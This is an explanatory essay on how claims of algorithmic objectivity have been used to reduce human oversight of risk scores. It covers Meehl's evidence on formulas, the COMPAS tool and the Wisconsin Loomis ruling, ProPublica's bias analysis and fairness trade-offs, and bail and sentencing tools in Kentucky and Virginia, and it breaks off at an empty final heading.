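# How claims of machine objectivity have been used to justify reduced human oversight

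## What machine objectivity means and what human oversight does

Machine objectivity is the idea that a formula or a computer program can assess people without the prejudice, mood or self-interest of a human official. The idea predates computers. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board on a points table to forecast which prisoners would break parole. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), Burgess hoped the table would be fairer and less political than the board's existing practice. Courts now consult risk scores, which are numbers or categories that estimate how likely someone is to do something, such as reoffend. Welfare agencies use software to look for fraud and overpayment, and employers use it to sort job applicants.

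An objectivity claim is a statement that a system's output is neutral, consistent, accurate or free of human bias, offered as a reason to trust it. People who sell or adopt these systems often make such claims. An efficiency claim is only that the system will be cheaper or faster. Either can be used to justify cutting human oversight, meaning all the human checks on a system, and the two are often made together. A claim made before an agency adopts a system may have helped cause the cut in oversight, but a defence first made after complaints began cannot have.

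### Four meanings of "objective"

The historians of science Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, call present usage of the word "hopelessly but interestingly confused", because people apply it to reliability, to correct procedure and to emotional detachment alike. For systems that make or inform decisions about people, it helps to separate four meanings:

1. Consistency: the same input always gives the same output.
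2. Exclusion: the designers have kept certain traits, such as race or sex, out of the inputs.
3. Accuracy: the output is correct.
4. Absence of discretion: no official's personal judgement enters the decision.

A system can be consistent and badly inaccurate. A rule that predicts every defendant will be rearrested for a violent crime within two years never varies, uses no personal traits, and leaves an official nothing to decide. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used a set of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in an experiment. Police rearrested 11% of them for violence, so the rule would be wrong about 89% of them. Its predictive value (the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome) would be 11%, and its false positive rate (the share of people without the predicted outcome who are wrongly flagged) would be 100%.

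A rule that predicts violence from nobody is right 89% of the time on those records, but it identifies no one who will reoffend. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, also reached 89%. Accuracy alone is therefore not very informative when the outcome is rare. For this reason, Lin and colleagues also measured the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a risk estimate at least as high as that of a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend.

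A system that excludes a protected trait such as ethnicity may still treat groups differently, because a seemingly neutral input such as a postcode can correlate with the trait and act as a proxy for it. Peng and Simard-Halm (2020) argue in *The Perils of Objectivity* that a tool built to ignore identity can also discard facts a judge needs to weigh a person's culpability. Such tools also tend to move discretion rather than remove it. Adding up the points in Burgess's table required no judgement, but expert opinion had already settled which of its 21 factors counted in a prisoner's favour.

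### Why officials bind themselves to rules

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter traced the appeal of decisions made without discretion to distrust. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) restates his argument that officials and professions submit to strict numerical rules when outsiders stop accepting their judgement, and that elites whom the public trusts need such rules much less.

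The main example is cost-benefit analysis, which the US Army Corps of Engineers developed before economists took it up. A 1936 law allowed a flood-control project to go ahead only if the Corps found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked public dams and canals, sent representatives to congressional hearings to attack the Corps's figures. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, counted benefits differently. The two methods gave contradictory answers when the agencies fought for more than a decade over which of them should build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Uniform methods looked like the only way to avoid another such fight, and both agencies gave up some autonomy to get them.

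Porter thinks people still exercise judgement under the rules. Accountants, for example, make many judgements behind an appearance of routine calculation. Rules that limit the discretion of the person nearest the case also give more power to whoever writes them. Standardised mental tests strengthened school principals against teachers, and statistical drug trials strengthened regulators against doctors.

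It is unclear how far this explains any particular system. Distrust can be mutual, as in Porter's example of tax law, where the state doubts that citizens would pay a fair share voluntarily and citizens would suspect a tax office with free discretion of abusing it. But an agency can buy software to save money without facing a crisis of confidence, and Porter's account explains less in such cases.

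Daston and Galison help to explain why machines came to look trustworthy. They studied scientific atlases, which are illustrated reference books in fields such as anatomy and botany. Eighteenth-century atlas makers took pride in choosing or composing the typical specimen. In the later nineteenth century, atlas makers came to see that choice as a temptation and turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. Daston and Galison call the new ideal mechanical objectivity: the observer must not intervene, and a machine is a good observer because it has no will of its own. This ideal is separate from accuracy. Many paintings resembled their subjects more closely than early photographs did, if only because the paintings had colour, but scientists preferred photographs because no artist's hand seemed to have shaped them. An official who trusts a score because no person produced it is reasoning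 in the same way, but the absence of a person does not show that the score is right.

### The case for formulas

Anyone defending human discretion must nevertheless address the strong evidence that formulas are often more accurate. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula is better at combining the same facts about a person to choose among a few possible outcomes. He found about 20 studies. In every one, the statistical method did as well as informal judgement or better, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

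Burgess's parole study, published in 1928 and covering 3,000 offenders, was the earliest. Its crude method was to count the favourable factors in each man's record. Recht compares the results with those of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would violate parole were right 30% of the time for one psychiatrist, 51% for the other and 51% for the count. Predictions of success were right 85%, 80% and 86% of the time, respectively. Grove and Meehl read the study a little differently, saying that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and markedly worse at predicting failure. They add that the psychiatrists left a sizable fraction of cases undecided, while the count covered everybody.

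The gap between 30% and 51% itself matters because one psychiatrist's warnings were much more reliable than the other's, and prisoners had no say in who read their files. Courts have a similar problem. Peng and Simard-Halm, who argue for judicial discretion, concede that the wide latitude of judges in American drug and mental health courts has led to disparate sentences for minority groups.

Later research added more studies, but the overall result stayed the same. Grove and Meehl report a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, of 136 studies on health and human behaviour. The mechanical method was clearly better in 64 of them, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and their training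 and experience made little difference. Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10% in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of that meta-analysis. A separate analysis of 48 predictions, which Recht also cites, favoured statistical methods in 52% and clinical judgement in 10%.

COMPAS has also predicted rearrest more accurately than people, but only under some conditions. An earlier experiment had found that untrained people recruited online did about as well as COMPAS. When Lin and colleagues repeated it, participants were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. In the original experiment, participants had learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do, and about half the defendants had been rearrested. Lin and colleagues then varied these conditions. On records where only 11% of defendants had a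 violent rearrest, participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, compared with 89% for COMPAS. Participants overestimated the risk even though the experimenters had repeatedly told them how rare violent rearrest was. The experiment did not test experienced judges, but the meta-analysis's finding about training gives little reason to expect that they would do much better.

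Recht offers a mathematical reason for all this. Group people by their recorded data, and let *q* be the share of a group who turn out to have the outcome. Everyone in the group must receive the same prediction *p*, because the data do not tell them apart. If S(*p*, 1) is the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome occurs, and S(*p*, 0) the penalty when it does not, the group's average penalty is

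*q* × S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × S(*p*, 0).

The only information about the people in this expression is *q*, a rate. If the penalty is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, a common choice, the best prediction is *p* = *q*. So once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average, the best method is almost by definition a statistical one. Recht calls the game rigged, but that may be too strong, because an average is a reasonable thing to care about when a parole board decides thousands of cases.

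### What the evidence leaves open

Meehl's example of an exception is a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. A person who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula. Meehl granted this, but replied that someone should then count how often clinicians are right when they announce an exception. That is a fair reply to a clinician who wants to overrule a formula on a hunch, but a much weaker one to a person who uses an appeal to correct the file. Recht's derivation takes the recorded data as given, so if the record shows the wrong income or another man's conviction, the formula will produce the best prediction for someone who matches the record rather than for the person being judged.

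Nor does a better average mean few mistakes. Burgess's count matched or beat both psychiatrists at spotting violators, and still about half of the men it marked as likely violators kept their parole. Peng and Simard-Halm describe a similar result from 1982, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested a scale for identifying high-rate offenders and more than half of the people it labelled high-risk did not belong there. (They call the 55% a false positive rate. It is a share of the people flagged, so it corresponds to a predictive value of 45%.)

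The studies also compared a formula with a person working alone, so they did not test whether an unchecked formula does better than a formula with a right of appeal. Grove and Meehl excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict while the formula had to cover everyone. Excluding them was sound practice for a fair comparison, but reviewers are useful partly because they can put off a decision until more evidence arrives. The studies were also about forecasts and diagnoses. A formula's advantage in forecasting does not carry over to establishing whether a claimant was overpaid last March, which depends on payslips. Sentencing is different again, because a court must decide what a person deserves as well as what the person may do next.

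Meehl's case for formulas rests entirely on counting hits and misses, so it can't justify ending audits. An agency that installs a formula and stops counting gives up the evidence that justified it. Old counts also become outdated. Recht notes that populations change faster than institutions update their rules, and that medical risk assessments may stay fixed for decades although they lose their value within years. Meehl never proposed eliminating clinicians, and Recht ends by urging care about which discretion an institution removes.

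### Where people can check a system

People can check a system at four points, and each exposes different errors.

Oversight begins before the system is used, when someone with the power to refuse approval examines its legal basis, inputs and error rates. This is the easiest time to find a proxy or an unlawful rule, but the review cannot show how the system will perform after the population changes.

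In case review, a person examines the evidence in an individual's case before the decision takes effect. The reviewer can notice the broken leg, or call an employer about a figure that looks wrong. Patterns across cases are hard for a reviewer to see, because each file may look unremarkable even if the system wrongly flags one ethnic group twice as often as another.

An appeal comes after the decision, and the affected person usually has to start it. To do so, they must know that a decision exists, understand the reasons for it and have the time and money to object. The appeal also depends on whether the burden of proof falls on the agency making an accusation or on the person accused. A right of appeal gives little protection to someone who must find seven-year-old payslips to disprove a computer's estimate.

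An outside audit is an examination by a body independent of the agency and the vendor. An auditor with the outcomes of thousands of cases can calculate false positive rates for each group and test whether the system still predicts anything. But the auditor needs access to the records and usually arrives after the system has affected many people.

Case review also distinguishes automated decisions from decision support. An automated decision takes effect without a person examining the individual case, as happened at scale under Robodebt, an Australian scheme for raising welfare debts. Decision support gives output, such as a score, to a person who formally makes the decision, as COMPAS does in sentencing hearings. In practice, decision support can easily turn into automated decision-making. Officials have a reason to follow a score if they must write a justification only when they depart from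 it. They may also follow it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which experimenters have studied directly. If caseloads rise until officials approve scores without opening the files, case review has stopped, even though nobody decided to abolish it and the system still counts as decision support in the procedure manual.

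## COMPAS and the Wisconsin sentencing ruling

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a computer program that estimates how likely people accused or convicted of crimes are to offend again. The American company Northpointe (now Equivant) developed it in 1998 to help corrections staff decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to offer them. Some judges later began to see the scores at sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score when choosing a sentence, even though Northpointe keeps its calculation method secret.

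### How COMPAS produces a score

*Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a fact sheet from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, counts 137 items in the full assessment. They cover criminal history, family, work, education, housing, relationships and attitudes. Staff take some answers from official records and get the rest from the person being assessed, by interview or questionnaire. Many of the answers don't affect the risk scores and only describe needs, such as drug treatment.

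Northpointe published the outline of its score for violent reoffending in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012):

score = − (*a* × current age) − (*b* × age at first arrest) + (*c* × history of violence) + (*d* × problems with work and education) + (*e* × history of noncompliance)

Noncompliance includes breaking the terms of probation. The letters *a* to *e* stand for weights, which Northpointe set according to how strongly, in its study data, each factor predicted later offences against people. The company did not publish the weights.

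A defendant's current age and age at first arrest greatly affect his COMPAS score. In Northpointe's own example, a 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33 has a record of arrests for assault, domestic violence and a weapons offence, but scores only 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, the same record would score 8. The crime he is being sentenced for would not count at either age, because Northpointe found that it did not help predict violence in general.

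A COMPAS score from 1 to 10 is a rank, not a probability. A 4 means that about 60% of a comparison group look riskier and 30% look less risky. The agency that buys COMPAS chooses the group. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), which answers questions from agencies, lists eight options: prison and parole, jail, probation or a mixture, each for men and for women. The same assessment answers can therefore produce different scores in different places, or in the same place after a change of group. Wisconsin used the mixed group for both prisoners and probationers until *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report, examined more than 21,000 of the state's assessments from 2012 and 2013 to find a better one.

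### What Northpointe and its supporters claimed

Wisconsin's corrections department made COMPAS its statewide tool in 2012. In that year's guide, Northpointe told users that "objective statistical assessments are, in fact, superior to human judgment". It also told agencies that the tool "works well between genders and ethnicities". These objectivity claims date from around the time Wisconsin adopted COMPAS, but they may not have been the main reason it did so. The Wisconsin court traced the state's interest in such tools to a policy, begun in 2004, of using research to improve public safety and reduce imprisonment.

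Northpointe cited Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis to support its claim that statistics beat human judgement, but the meta-analysis covers formulas in general, not COMPAS. In Northpointe's own tests, COMPAS had a 68% to 71% chance of ranking a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, compared with 50% for guessing. There was little independent evidence on such tools. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the news organisation ProPublica, describes a 2013 review of 19 of them by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh, who found that researchers had usually tested each tool in only one or two American studies, often run by the tool's own developers.

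Supporters of evidence-based sentencing, the use of research on reoffending to guide sentences, made similar claims, though they had no product to sell. The CSG Justice Center's *Risk Instruments Guide* (2020) refers to "overwhelming evidence" that structured assessments are more accurate and consistent than subjective ones. The Wisconsin court had warned judges in 2004 about conclusions that seem "intuitively correct at the moment".

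Northpointe went further in a March 2015 white paper. *Connecting the Dots* (Brennan and Ilarraza, 2015) described the need for a "more scientifically objective approach to sentence decision-making" and listed "length of sentence" among the decisions that risk and needs assessments should inform. Tim Brennan, who had created COMPAS, and Ilarraza presented such tools as a remedy for mass imprisonment and added that professional discretion must prevail. But they also recommended more incarceration for high-risk offenders, so risk scores could lengthen some sentences as well as shorten others.

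### How the score reached Eric Loomis's judge

In early 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. They believed he had driven the car, but Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

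A corrections officer then prepared a presentence report on Loomis's background and attached his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales: pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report included an instruction that risk scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor nevertheless presented the scores as "factors in determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

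Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused, saying that the scores had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them.

### Secrecy, group data and gender

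Loomis argued before the state's Supreme Court that using the scores had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure.

Loomis argued that the secrecy of COMPAS violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court had found a violation of due process because a judge based a death sentence partly on a report that the defence had not seen in full. Loomis compared COMPAS to that report because Northpointe treated how COMPAS calculated its scores as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed, because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment, which listed 21 questions about his record with the answers. He could dispute any answer, or argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong.

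This adequately answers a complaint about wrong data, but not one about wrong weights. Loomis's assessment recorded 12 earlier arrests. If the true number had been 11, he could have pointed that out, but he could not have learned whether the correction moved him from high risk to medium. He also could not find out how much his age had contributed, or argue that a factor counted for too much. The law required him to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the judge had relied on an improper factor, and he had to do this without seeing the calculation because it was a trade secret. The judge could not see it either, so nobody in the courtroom could check it.

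Loomis also argued that COMPAS scores describe groups, so using them violated his right to an individualized sentence. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, had written in its guide that risk assessment "is not about prediction at the individual level". The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score might be unconstitutional, but it thought that a judge who weighed the score with other evidence was still giving an individualized sentence. It noted that the corrections department expected staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases. Researchers have studied how often judges in other states depart from risk scores.

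The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that it treated gender as a cause of crime. The state's lawyers replied that it assessed men and women in the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same gender. Northpointe's 2012 answers to agencies support the state, since they list separate comparison groups for men and women. If the state was right, the adjustment probably helped Loomis, because men reoffend more often than women and the same level of risk therefore ranks lower among men. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on it. It did not decide whether the practice violated the right to equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that argument.

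### Limits and warnings

The court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in deciding whether community supervision would be safe and effective, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply. Deciding that community supervision would be unsafe usually means choosing prison, so a judge who considers the score when making the first decision, as the ruling allows, comes close to using it to make the second.

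The court also required five warnings in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment:

- Northpointe has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
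- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The missing validation study was a failure of oversight that began long before Loomis's appeal. Wisconsin had adopted COMPAS statewide four years earlier and still had not completed a statistical test of how well it predicted reoffending among the state's own offenders. Northpointe had advised agencies that it was "always prudent to have your own local validation study" in case of a court challenge. Mixed results elsewhere also gave Wisconsin reason to conduct one. A New York study found satisfactory accuracy, but the researchers who examined COMPAS for California's prison department in 2007 could not recommend using it for individuals. A 2010 California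 study found that the general score met the conventional standard but the violence score did not.

Two justices wrote concurring opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked, but "[f]ew answers were available". Northpointe had asked to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, but the court had refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson thought this was a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get". She would have required judges to evaluate the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it.

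If the justices could not get an explanation after full briefing and argument, a trial judge is unlikely to get one from five short warnings. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, also titled *State v. Loomis* (2017), develops this objection. Judges cannot tell from the warnings how strong the criticisms are or how far to discount a score. People also tend to anchor on a number once they have seen it, even if the evidence behind it is weak.

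Anchoring makes it hard to assess the judge's statement that the score had made no difference to Loomis's sentence, because judges cannot easily know what they would have decided without a number they had already seen. The statement may have been true, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. In another Wisconsin case, the judge thought the score had mattered. Paul Zilly, accused of stealing a lawnmower and some tools, had a plea deal with no prison time, the ProPublica reporter Julia Angwin told WNYC Studios. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison. After Brennan testified that he disliked the idea of COMPAS as the sole evidence for a decision, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months. According to ProPublica's story, reprinted by Outlook India, the judge added that the sentence would probably have been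 18 months in the first place without COMPAS.

In both cases a judge still made the decision, with lawyers present and an appeal available. Wisconsin had made it harder for the defence to test a piece of evidence, and had not tested it independently. Claims of objectivity explain only part of this. The court valued COMPAS for providing more complete information than intuition, which is a claim about accuracy, and it openly doubted whether the tool was neutral between races. Northpointe kept its formula secret for commercial reasons.

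### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

One source of the court's doubts about race was an analysis that ProPublica had published in May 2016, two months before the ruling. Its reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked public records to see who faced new charges within two years. They counted medium and high scores (5 to 10) as predictions of reoffending. Their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

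| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score, and three times as likely to have a high score. It also found COMPAS less accurate than Northpointe had reported, ranking pairs of defendants correctly 63.6% of the time, compared with 68% in a company study.

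Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan replied for Northpointe that ProPublica had used the wrong statistics. They wrote that ProPublica had ignored the different reoffending rates of Black and white defendants, and that COMPAS was equally accurate for both groups. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), a manual for judges and lawyers, quotes their argument. ProPublica's own predictive values fit this argument fairly well, since a medium or high score proved wrong for 37% of the Black defendants who received one and 41% of the white defendants. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel separately reanalysed the data and also found no racial bias by the accepted standards for psychological tests.

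In the 2015 white paper, Brennan and Ilarraza had earlier argued that statistical tools were superior to human judgement partly because they produced fewer false positives. The two positions are consistent, since comparing COMPAS with judges on the same defendants holds the reoffending rate constant, while comparing racial groups does not. But the overall number of false positives does not show which defendants are affected.

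ProPublica also misapplied a date cutoff in its data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The true predictive values are therefore lower than those in the table, but the correction has little effect on the false positive rates.

### Why both sets of figures can be right

Simple arithmetic connects the two sides' measures. Suppose that a share *p* of a group of *N* people reoffend. Let TPR be the share of reoffenders whom a tool flags, and PPV its predictive value. The tool correctly flags *N* × *p* × TPR people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by that ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing the result by the number of people who do not reoffend, *N* × (1 − *p*), gives the false positive rate:

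false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (its PPV), and it flags 60% of the people who reoffend (its TPR). In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since only 60% of its flags are correct, it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one in the first group.

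Equalising the false positive rates would mean giving up something else. If the first group's rate fell to 17% and the predictive value stayed at 60%, the tool could flag only about 26% of that group's reoffenders. If it still flagged 60% of them, its predictive value for the group would have to rise to about 78%, which would require a more accurate tool. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool produces no false positives.

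The same formula attributes about three-quarters of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County to the difference in reoffending rates. For all defendants together, COMPAS had a predictive value of 61% and flagged 63% of reoffenders. If both figures had been the same for each group, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the rest of the gap arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

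The reoffending rates are open to question. ProPublica could count only the offences that led to charges, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. It quotes a 2013 study of a different risk tool, which suggested that "systematic bias within the justice system" might distort the measurement of reoffending. If it does, equal predictive values would show only that COMPAS predicts arrests equally well for each group.

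"Unbiased" can therefore mean that a flag is equally reliable for every group, or that people who will not reoffend are equally likely to be wrongly flagged, whatever their group. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both standards. Statisticians can calculate the errors each standard would produce, but choosing between them is a policy decision about who should bear those errors. The Wisconsin court alerted judges to the question but did not choose a standard.

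### COMPAS after the ruling

*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. Michigan had been working on its own approach since 2012, when a committee that included prosecutors, appellate defenders and court representatives failed to agree on what COMPAS information to put in presentence reports. In a pilot that began in Kalamazoo County in 2015, corrections staff added COMPAS results on defendants' needs, such as drug treatment or housing, to the reports. According to the Michigan Department of Corrections, after almost 350 reports the two judges involved found that the information had not changed their sentences but had helped them match probation conditions to the person. This use is much closer to the original purpose of COMPAS, and an error would do less harm.

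The department's 2017 manual briefly summarizes ProPublica's criticism of racial bias in COMPAS and devotes much more space to the replies, including Northpointe's statement that the data did not support a claim of racial bias. Judges who relied on the manual would have learned more about Northpointe's preferred standard of fairness than about the alternative.

Equivant has since introduced a shorter version, COMPAS-R, and advertises its scoring as "point-additive, transparent". If defendants can see the points for each answer, they can recalculate their scores and work out which answers affected them most, which Loomis could not do. That would resolve much of his complaint about secrecy, but defendants would still not know how often the scores are wrong for people in their own state. Finding that out requires tracking what people do after they are scored.

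## What judges in Kentucky and Virginia did with risk scores

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said that the COMPAS scores had made no difference. Nobody can test such a claim on a single case, but researchers can test it across thousands of cases if a state introduces a risk tool on a known date and keeps good records. Virginia introduced one for some felony sentences in 2002, and Kentucky required risk assessment in bail decisions in 2011. The tools were decision support, since judges in both states kept the final say.

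Both states wanted to lock up fewer low-risk people, a goal that had more to do with resources than with neutrality. Kentucky was responding to a decade of growth in its jails and prisons, and Virginia needed prison beds. But in a brief on the two states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) also describe supporters' hope that data-driven tools "will standardize decisions" about detention and sentencing.

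### Kentucky's bail law

Bail sets the conditions on which an arrested person may leave jail before trial. In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the person, calculates a risk score and describes the case to a judge, usually by telephone. The judge decides within a few minutes, without the defendant on the call. In 2011, the score came from 12 yes-or-no questions. Another pending case added 7 points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added 1. Judges heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

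Kentucky's House Bill 463, which took effect in June 2011, required judges to consider a defendant's risk level and recommended releasing everyone at low or moderate risk without an upfront bail payment. Judges who disagreed had to give the pretrial officer a reason, but "flight risk" was enough.

About 90% of defendants scored low enough to be recommended for release without money bail, although judges had been granting it in only 32% of cases. Albright notes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024) that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. The formula ranked defendants by risk, and the legislature chose how many of them to release.

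Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared trends before and after the law. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), which interviewed her. The effect was greater for people whom the tool rated low or moderate risk.

More than half of the change had disappeared by the start of 2016, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Judges faced no consequences for ignoring the assessment.

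### Why the recommendation mattered at all

In June 2011, low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky gained a recommendation based on their risk scores. Judges could already hear the risk levels before then, and the formula did not change that month, so the recommendation should have had no effect if scores influence judges only by telling them who is risky. Albright tested this with more than 130,000 initial bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, comparing these defendants with high-risk defendants, who did not gain a recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by about half, or roughly 15 percentage points, for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to the high-risk group.

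Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed what a mistake would cost the judge. In a simple model, a judge sets money bail when

P(misconduct if released) × cost of being blamed for it > P(detention if bail is set) × cost of detaining someone

where misconduct means missing court or being rearrested. Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. If the judge counts the blame as 10 times as costly as a detention, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, and the cost of blame falls from 10 to 4, the left side drops to 0.4 and the judge releases the same defendant. The prediction of risk has not changed.

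Some judges, however, may have ignored the risk levels until the law required judges to consider them. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the levels by comparing defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, who all received the same recommendation. The "low" label made lenient bail 6.7 percentage points more likely before the law and 8.3 points more likely after it. The ratio suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 81% of cases. After adjusting for the other 19%, the 2025 version of Albright's paper finds that recommendations increased lenient bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

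A second check seems to me the more persuasive one.

Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors, the share given lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%, even though any judge could see without a label that they were low risk.

### Who received the leniency

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants received lenient bail at similar rates (30% and 31%). The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Albright found this gap even between defendants with identical scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so if judges had followed every recommendation, they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

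Most of the unequal effect on Black and white defendants came from differences between judges. When Albright compared defendants who had the same judge, the effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a response about 4 points weaker. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges less political cover in racially mixed places. But this relationship is no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether a county is rural, so something else about cities may explain it. The 2025 version of the paper leaves the race result out of its abstract and introduction.

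Kentucky's legislature gave every judge the same rule and the same risk scores. Judges still made inconsistent decisions, and defendants' chances of release before trial came to depend more on where police arrested them.

### Virginia's diversion tool

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and had a new sentencing commission build a risk tool to choose them. The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see who was convicted of another felony within three years. Its tool, which went statewide in July 2002, was public, unlike COMPAS, and added points for age, gender, employment, marital status, criminal record and type of offence.

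The tool covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheet. If the score was low enough, the cover sheet carried a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which could mean probation. Judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the guidelines now allowed both the alternative punishment and the original jail or prison term, so a judge could refuse the alternative without explaining why.

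In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just below the tool's cut-off, whom it recommended for diversion, with those just above it, who were otherwise almost identical. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it.

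The second comparison used records from 2000 to 2004 to compare changes for eligible offenders with changes for ineligible ones. It found no overall effect on the chance of incarceration or the length of sentences, though low scorers served less time and high scorers served more. If this shift had put the more dangerous people in prison, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

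### Young defendants and racial gaps

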